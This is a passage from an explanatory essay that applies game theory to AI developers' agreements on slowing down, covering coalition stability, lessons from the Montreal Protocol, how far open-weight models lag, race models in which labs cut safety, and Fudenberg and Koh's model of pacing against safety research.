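| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

When a developer leaves an agreement of four, it cuts its own effort from 4 units to 1, and the three others each cut theirs from 4 to 3. The leaver therefore loses the benefit of six units of effort, half from its own cut and half from the others'. The others' cuts are the only punishment for leaving, and they are too small to outweigh what the leaver saves on its own effort. In an agreement of three, a member does equally well whether it stays or leaves. A third developer will therefore join if it is willing to do so without gaining, but a fourth will not join.

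An agreement among three developers captures 67% of the gain from full cooperation when there are four developers in all, 32% when there are six, and 12% when there are ten. With six developers, each gets a payoff of 5.5 if there is no agreement and 18 if all six join. If only three join, each member gets 7.5 and each outsider gets 11.5, so every developer would prefer that the three members come from the other five.

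### Is three a law?

The limit of three depends on several assumptions. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) sets out the standard ones: players decide once, and all at the same time, whether to join; there is a single agreement open to all; and members keep their promises. A player considering leaving also assumes that the others will stay.

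That last assumption can decide whether an agreement lasts. Take an agreement of five developers out of six, in which each member gets 13.5. A member that leaves would get 17.5 if the other four stayed. But an agreement of four is unstable, and once another member leaves, the first leaver gets only 11.5. A member that foresees this stays. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews several models with farsighted players and also shows that the stable group can be larger when leaving brings a loss. In the example here, a developer gains 7.5 by leaving a full agreement, so any loss greater than that would keep all six in. Such a loss might come from customers or staff who cared enough about the agreement to abandon a company that left it.

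Larger agreements can also be stable if the cost of further effort rises steeply at first and then flattens out, because members then respond to each new entrant with a large increase in effort, which makes joining worthwhile. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) shows that such agreements can still achieve little. With 100 countries and a cost curve that makes 23 members stable, the 23rd entrant causes the others to multiply their efforts by 130. Effort cannot exceed what a full agreement would choose, so it has to start from almost nothing, and the 23 achieve a negligible fraction of what all 100 could.

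If developers can only contribute or hold back, as in the linear public-goods game, the stable number of members is often different from three. A group of k members gains from contributing if ka is above 1. With six developers and a at one third, that takes four members, who each get 1.33, compared with 1 if nobody contributes. If one left, the other three would no longer gain by contributing and would stop, so the leaver would get only 1. All four therefore stay. A fifth developer would not join, because it would get 1.67 inside the agreement and already gets 2.33 outside it.

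Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows that the number of members needed can be very large when the gains are small. In one of his examples, a treaty among 150 countries ends if any of them leaves. Each country pays 149 and gets back 150, a net gain of only 1. He concludes that countries can sustain global cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. In his model, members are easier to keep from cheating than from leaving. The worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat that keeps it from leaving also keeps it from cheating.

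Repetition seems to remove the limit. When the developers play the game with quadratic costs every year, grim trigger can sustain full cooperation for any N if δ is at least 1/2, as the FAO report shows. The punishment is larger than in the membership model because all developers drop back to an effort of 1 for good, whereas in the membership model the remaining members reduce their effort only slightly after a departure.

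As in the two-player game, though, they would all prefer a fresh start, so Barrett asks what happens if the punishers must prefer punishing to forgiving. Suppose that one developer in the linear public-goods game has cheated and makes amends by contributing alone for a year while the others hold back. Each punisher gets 1 + a that year but would get Na by forgiving at once, so it prefers to punish only if 1 + a is at least Na. With a total return (Na) of 2, this condition fails for any group of three or more. In a group of three, each punisher would get 1.67 from punishing and 2 from forgiving. If the total return were 1.4, each would get 1.47 from punishing, and the threat would be credible.

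This demanding standard requires the punishers to agree quickly on forgiveness, and it rules out full cooperation but not partial restraint. Companies that want a reputation for firmness might also accept a bad year rather than forgive. But AI developers do face this conflict, because the more they believe that mutual restraint prevents a catastrophe, the less willing they should be to abandon it when one company cheats.

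### Tipping points and conditional pledges

In the games so far, a developer does better by not contributing, no matter how many others contribute, unless its choice affects what they do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied such problems in the 1970s, compared the payoffs from cooperating and not cooperating at every possible number of cooperators. In some games, players prefer to cooperate only when the number of cooperators is above a critical level, so once enough have joined, the rest follow out of self-interest.

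A threshold public good can have this effect. Suppose six developers know that at least four of them must contribute to avert a disaster, that contributing lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and that averting the disaster raises everyone's payoff by 4. If exactly three others contribute, a developer gains 3 by becoming the fourth. If fewer do, its effort is wasted. In equilibrium, either exactly four contribute or nobody does. If all six must contribute, the game is a six-player stag hunt.

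But the developers have to know the threshold. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number from one to six. Whatever the others do, one more contribution then has only a one-in-six chance of being decisive. Its expected value is 4/6, less than its cost of 1, so nobody contributes, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same reversal for climate policy. Experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that players may need to know the threshold to within 10% to 30%. Nobody knows with anything like that precision how many AI developers must slow down, or by how much.

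The parties can include a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until a given number have joined. In the six-developer membership game, if the clause required all six, each developer would get 18 if everyone joined and 5.5 if anyone stayed out, so all would join. But once five have signed, they would rather go ahead without the sixth, for 13.5 each, than abandon the agreement and get 5.5. If the sixth expects them to waive the clause, it stays out and gets 25.5.

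Some treaties have used this kind of threat. Barrett's chapter *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 between the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom, which acted for Canada. If the parties could not agree on a remedy for a violation, any one of them could end the whole treaty by giving notice. The threat was believable because there were few parties and a return to unrestricted hunting would have hurt them all. But in most treaties, membership ends up well above the required minimum, which Barrett takes as a sign that the minimum mainly helps countries coordinate and seldom deters free riders.

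A developer can also make a conditional pledge, promising to slow down if at least k others do. How many developers slow down can depend on whether these pledges take effect one at a time or all at once. Suppose six developers require 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others respectively, and each waits until it sees that many slow down. The first slows down, then the second, and so on until all six have. If the second had required two others instead of one, the first would have slowed down alone and nobody would have followed. But if all six sign one agreement that takes effect for everyone at once, they all slow down under either set of pledges, since each has five partners.

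Developers that start together can still break their pledges. With six developers and a total return of 2, a signatory that secretly breaks its pledge gets 2.67 in the first year instead of 2. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* likewise argues that countries' promises to match one another's cuts are cheap talk if the countries are free to renege. The pledges would hold in a stag hunt, and *Earth stewardship* suggests that countries could turn a prisoner's dilemma into one if they came to prefer doing their part whenever most others do theirs.

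### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, gave outsiders a material reason to join. *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to discourage the export of technology for making these chemicals, and the treaty provided for bans on products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's controls.

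A small change to the public-goods game shows how such a ban creates a tipping point. Suppose there are six countries, *a* is one third, and each country gains 0.4 from each trading partner. Members and outsiders trade only within their own groups.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
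| 5 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

Once four other countries are members, a country does better by joining, and the agreement then holds without any further threat. If the countries kept trading freely, a country's payoff would always be 0.67 higher outside the agreement. But the trade ban does not help the first few members, who give up most of their trade and get little in return.

Something similar seems to have happened in the market for refrigerants. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market open to non-members shrank as countries joined the treaty, until the rest had little choice but to follow. India, which planned to expand its production of the chemicals, resisted at first. Under the treaty, richer members also helped pay poorer members' costs and shared technology with them.

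The largest economies had reason to act alone, so recruiting the protocol's first few members was not a problem. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. If no other country took part, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that substitutes for the chemicals were available and that scientists largely agreed on the causes and the solutions. The trade ban therefore mattered most for bringing in countries that would otherwise have stayed out and for keeping production from moving to them. AI developers that want to copy the protocol need a core group that benefits from restraint even before others join.

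### How long can the leaders act without the followers?

Barrett assumes identical players, but a few AI companies build the most capable models. If most of the danger comes from those models, an agreement among these leaders could remove most of it for a while. But when the leaders slow down, the followers benefit from the lower risk, catch up, and may win customers who want the newest model.

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No one can recall such a model once it is public, even under an agreement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon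 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind when they came out.

Mozilla gives a similar estimate of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, but that figure does not show how long the gap would take to close. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may grow to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

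These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the leaders could act alone. Let L be the followers' lag, in days of progress at the leaders' normal pace. If the leaders slow to a fraction s of that pace and the followers advance at a fraction f of it, the gap closes after L/(f − s) days.

| Followers' lag | Leaders stop, followers keep their pace | Leaders at half pace, followers keep theirs | Leaders at half pace, followers at three-quarters |
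|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 93 days | 186 days | 372 days |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The last column matters because followers learn from the leaders. If much of their progress comes from distillation and from copying the leaders' proven methods, they will slow down when the leaders do. A follower that depended on the leaders completely could never overtake them. The current lag doesn't show how much followers depend on the leaders, because it was measured while the leaders were moving at full speed. Raschka's figures also exclude unreleased models, so the leaders' true lead may be longer. But a leader might abandon the agreement well before anyone caught up, particularly if it was losing sales. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that cheaper open models may already be undermining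 the American bet on frontier models.

The number of developers that must join also changes as the followers reach the frontier. Suppose four companies are alone there and the total return to restraint is 2, so a is one half. At least three must join for restraint to leave its members better off than if they all gave it up. If four followers then arrive and the same total return is spread over eight developers, a drops to one quarter and at least five must join. The original four would each get exactly 1 from keeping their agreement, no more than if they all gave it up. None of the four companies whose heads endorsed a slowdown is Chinese, so a lasting agreement would probably need developers from a second country.

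The leaders could try to make joining worthwhile, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. They could share safety research and early access to their models with members only, and make distillation harder for everyone else. Chip controls would put more pressure on outsiders, but governments impose those, so they count as external enforcement. The leaders' offer is worth most at the start of a slowdown, since access to their models loses value as the followers catch up.

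## What changes when the winner of a race takes most of the gains?

In the games so far, a developer that falls behind one year can still earn money the next. Many models of AI development assume instead that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system wins a large and lasting prize. Such a prize weakens the argument that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. Normally, a developer that cheats gains now but loses its rivals' cooperation later, whereas one that wins the prize by cheating no longer needs that cooperation.

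Suppose A and B play the careful-or-fast game every year at p = 0.1, and a developer that breaks the agreement has a chance w of finishing a decisive system before its rival can respond. If it succeeds, it earns Y in every later year. If it fails, both race from then on, as under grim trigger. Neither can finish the system while both are careful. Keeping the agreement now pays only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − w(Y − P)).

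Two careful developers together earn 20 a year, so a Y of 20 means the winner takes over the whole market. A Y of 50 means the decisive system also makes the market much larger.

| Chance that cheating wins the race (w) | Lowest δ if the winner earns 20 a year | Lowest δ if the winner earns 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.55 | none is high enough |
| 20% | 0.76 | none is high enough |
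| 30% | none is high enough | none is high enough |

Patience stops helping at some point because a patient developer also puts more weight on a permanent victory. When Y is 50, an 8% chance of winning by cheating is enough to make the agreement fail at every δ.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race that happens only once. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to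 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is close to 0, winning depends mainly on taking fewer precautions than the other teams, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

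If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they have less chance of winning safely. If every team knows all the capabilities, a leader that is Δ ahead of the second team chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety it can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut its own and overtake.

For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

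| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, as expected, but the effect of information is more surprising. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know one another's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. As µ grows, both an all-weak field and a close second team become less likely, but the chance of a close second team falls more slowly.

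Two of these patterns have exceptions. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, more information lowers the risk for two teams, from 56% when each knows only its own capability to 42% when both know everything. More teams can also make a race safer. When µ is 5, enmity is still 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

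These results complicate voluntary agreements, because members need to observe one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. Secrecy and trust conflict less if inspectors can confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests without revealing how strong its next model is.

### When luck matters too

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give luck a role in a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

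e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is harmful for states to know how close they are to each other. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, full information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies to a special case, but it is the relevant case if a small lead decides the race.

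Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with historical races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built more of its own. By 1961, it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. Four or five chosen cases cannot test a model with this many parameters, but they show that news about a rival can either start a race or make one unnecessary.

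The model also covers races in which the loser's mistakes can cause harm, as when both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own safety choice. If both sides contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's conduct mattered. This version fits AI companies better, because all of them train and release models long before anyone wins.

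A race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits if it has little chance of winning. If it badly wants to win and has a fair chance of doing so with poorly understood technology, it may take the risk, but it becomes more careful if it catches up.

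Safety research can also backfire in their model. In an example with low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold back until they know more. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would increase the overall danger, because both would stop waiting. Further improvements would reduce the danger again.

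### Why does retaliation fail when the prize is near?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) again allows for retaliation. Two developers race through W rounds, and in each round they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c per round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves v times as fast, but it has a chance r of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Others may also discover its conduct in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round. The first to finish takes a prize B, or they share it if they tie.

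A developer's strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move, as in tit-for-tat. The model has 100 virtual developers, which tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more. One strategy tends to displace another if it earns more than the other against an even mix of the two.

Suppose the prize is so large and near that the market benefits hardly matter. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it v times as fast, so everyone is better off with safety only if r > 1 − 1/v. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, and gets it sooner. Safety therefore spreads only if

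1/2 > (1 − r) × v × 3/2, or r > 1 − 1/(3v).

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, safety would leave everyone better off, but the unsafe strategy takes over.

Conditional safety does no better than unconditional safety here. A conditionally safe developer starts racing in the second round, after seeing its rival race in the first, but the rival is already ahead and takes the whole prize. Retaliation costs the rival some market income, but that loss is trivial compared with the prize.

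When the prize is very distant, the income from each round determines which strategy spreads. Suppose b = 4 and c = 1, with no chance of discovery. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid a setback. One bad round out of a million makes no difference, so a conditionally safe developer earns 1 against another like it and 2 against an unsafe rival. The unsafe developer earns 2(1 − r) against either, where r is the risk of a setback. Conditional safety therefore spreads if 3 > 4(1 − r), which holds when r is above 25%. A developer that is always safe earns only 0.6 against an unsafe one, so its strategy spreads only when r is above 64%.

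Between these extremes, the same payoffs give the following thresholds for a long race:

| Prize divided by number of rounds (B/W) | Risk above which everyone gains from safety | Risk above which conditional safety spreads | Risk above which unconditional safety spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| 1 | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| 4 | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |

Reciprocity loses most of its effect well before the prize becomes far larger than the other payoffs. Once the prize divided by the number of rounds exceeds about a quarter of the market benefit, conditional safety can't spread at some levels of risk where everyone would gain from safety.

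The 25% figure favors reciprocity because the payoff formula leaves out the risk of a setback that a conditionally safe developer would face while copying an unsafe rival. With that risk included, the threshold for reciprocity with a distant prize would be 50%, still below the 64% for unconditional safety. Han and colleagues also conclude that developers should sometimes take more risks when the prize is distant, but they count only the developers' own payoffs.

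Additional competitors make matters worse. With N developers and a near prize, safety spreads only if

r > 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For five developers and a v of 1.5, the threshold is 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others. A chance of discovery helps mainly when the prize is distant, because losing a few rounds' income barely affects a developer that is about to win. When it is distant and others discover unsafe conduct in half of all rounds, unconditional safety spreads even without any setbacks. Researchers have since added sanctions to the model and had people play a similar race for money.

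In *The IAEA Solution*, also a draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that an evolutionary model leaves out strategic choice and relies on a kind of natural selection to remove unsafe developers. A handful of companies will not run the race often enough to learn by copying the winners. The result for near prizes also depends heavily on assuming that a one-round head start decides the race. If luck or a burst of effort could make up for a lost round, retaliation could still deprive the cheat of the prize.

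### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

A developer may race even if it expects the result to be bad for itself. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it if there is no disaster, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 20. Building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a company with no rivals would not build it. If a rival is certain to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8. The company is better off by 6 if it builds AGI first, because it faces the same expected loss from disaster either way.

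*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this cancellation for a race in which everyone bears the same cost of catastrophe. The size of that cost does not affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival go first. As with Conitzer's candles, this holds only if another racer adds no danger. If the company's entry raised the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, winning would be worth −11, and the company would do better to stay out.

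Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that all firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though AGI has a negative expected value for each. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that in a market with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can also put more into safety.

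According to the same account, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals slow only part of the way, and how they respond depends on how the race rewards the winner. Rivals slow down in the main cases under both accounts, but a partial response may leave the restrained firm worse off than its rivals and most of the danger in place.

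Gan also estimates how much of the rush comes from the prize. In the main scenario, three laboratories go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in 18 months. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Each laboratory races partly because it wants to win and partly because it bears only some of the danger it creates. Of these two causes, removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and following the common rule. The share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

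These percentages depend on an assumed speed. Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to making models more capable, then sets the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the danger to others would justify racing only if a month's delay reduced it by less than 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If companies are rushing for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, that effect is also counted in the prize's share. Gan's laboratories also choose one pace for the whole period, while the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change theirs at any time.

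### Could rivals share the gains?

Developers could reduce the pressure to race by promising to share the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a windfall clause, under which the winner gives up part of its gains, can remove that pressure if the share is right. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing would reduce enmity. For two teams with full information and µ = 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. But the winner would have to pay when it no longer needed anything from the others, so the clause is not self-enforcing. Companies would have to make it a contract that a court could enforce even against a very powerful winner.

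Stafford and Trager examine a bargain that avoids this problem. A leader shares some of its older discoveries with a laggard, and in return the laggard does no research of its own on the most powerful technology. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both race from then on. They base the bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

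Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments instead, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to share.

Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends on how far apart they are. In one example with high stakes, the bargain works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share. A larger prize can make cooperation easier by giving the leader more reason to make a deal with a rival that might overtake it.

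This agreement survives a winner-takes-most race because it lets the leader win. A competitor leaves the race and avoids repeating the leader's accidents, but the leader does not have to slow down. Frontier developers that want a joint slowdown need more than this agreement provides, and several are close enough to the front to believe they could win.

### Is there one decisive prize?

So far, taking the lead has not ended the race. When Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks in late 2025, OpenAI diverted resources to catch up, and both companies remained at the frontier. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary ones, according to Raschka's measurements. If rivals can match a breakthrough that quickly, a developer that cheats on an agreement gains only a temporary advantage.

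In the careful-or-fast game, how long the winner's advantage lasts makes a large difference. With a δ of 0.9, a winner that earns 50 a year and a permanent advantage, the agreement fails once cheating has more than a 7% chance of winning the race. If the advantage lasts one year and both developers race afterwards, the agreement holds until that chance exceeds 74%.

Some authors doubt that the prize is as large as race models assume, an objection also made in *Against racing to AGI*. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition with China is a race at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the possibility of a large prize more seriously. A key issue it raises is whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Fear that a winner could do so might lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners,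 even if no such advantage is possible.

A lead of a few months is worth little now but may be worth more later, so the present market cannot settle the question. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that the first half of the 18-month advance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower that stayed three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. This acceleration is an assumption, and shared methods or leaked models might let followers keep up. But if the scenario is roughly right, developers could keep an agreement for years while each lead is temporary, then find it much harder to keep just as their systems become most dangerous.

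## Can fear of a shared disaster make rivals slow down by themselves?

A developer that expects to win a decisive prize can ignore the threat of retaliation. But if the contest has no end point and a disaster would ruin every developer, rivals might slow down without promising each other anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask how dangerous AI would have to be for that to happen. They model the proposal in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Their paper is dated 24 September 2026, twelve days after the heads of four companies endorsed a slower pace.

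### A race against safety research

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A firm is racing at speed 1 and paused at speed 0. Its capability is the distance it has covered so far. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm is pacing when it keeps level with safety by moving at speed g.

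There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds safety. Once the more capable firm's does, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate may rise as the gap between capability and safety widens. The hazard continues during a pause, because the existing model stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

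Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Firm A's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A and B are the two firms' capabilities. Development costs nothing, and both firms discount future profits at rate r.

Theorem 1, the first main result, compares the extra growth from racing with the danger. Profits grow at rate α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate but exposes the profits to a hazard of λ. Both firms are better off racing when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

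Now suppose the rival races whatever happens. A leader that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α in growth, which is more than before because its rival does not slow too. In return, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The leader benefits from slowing alone only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the levels of risk into three regions:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety cannot pace for ever. Either could break away and be sure of earning at least as much as in a joint race.
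- **Between the cutoffs:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Against a rival that always races, a leader would gain by pacing until the rival had almost caught up.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader sometimes races a little further, then waits for it. After that, both keep pace with safety. The firms respond only to the current state of the race, not to what either did earlier.

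In an illustrative example, not calibrated to any company, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and the hazard is the same at any distance above safety. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. If a unit of time is ten years, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. On that scale, profits grow by 10% a year in a joint race and by 5% under joint pacing, and the firms discount at 30% a year.

For each unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ). A leader that paces alone while its rival races gets 1/(r + β − gα) = 1/3, provided the rival is too far behind ever to catch up.

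| Hazard (λ) | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a joint race that starts level with safety would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

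### When racing suits the firms but not the public

At a hazard of 0.25, two racing firms have a 22% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and disaster is eventually certain if they never stop. Each firm still prefers racing to pacing, because racing is worth 0.444 to it and pacing is worth 0.4. The firms have no common interest in restraint, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and no pact between them will bring about restraint, however well they can monitor each other.

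The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster does to everyone else. Suppose everyone else would lose H in a disaster and discounts the future as steeply as the firms do. Their expected loss from a joint race is then 0.25/3.25 of H, or about 0.077H, while the two firms together gain 0.089 by racing instead of pacing. Racing therefore does more harm than good once H exceeds about 1.2 times what one firm initially earns in a unit of time. This comparison leaves out what customers gain from faster progress, but the losses from a real catastrophe could be far larger than one company's profits.

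The firms would prefer pacing if they bore enough of that loss themselves. In the same example, each would have to lose about 0.6 in a disaster on top of its lost profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a related point about two players who each lose D in a disaster. Each considers only its own D, although together they lose 2D, so both deploy too early even if bystanders' losses are left out.

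Much of the argument over who should set the pace comes from this gap. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Karpf's suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leader fits better with a pact under which everyone slows down equally, because in the pacing equilibrium the leader has to let its rival catch up.

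The public also has an interest in speed. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would cost many people outside the companies.

Even when the firms share an interest in restraint, the arrangement they prefer may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 2 covers constant hazards between the two cutoffs. If r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. A discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would satisfy the condition, with the other figures unchanged. Pacing carries no risk in this model, but taking turns moves the frontier above the safety line. A voluntary pact can therefore be stable and profitable for its members while exposing everyone to an avoidable disaster.

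### Slowing down first

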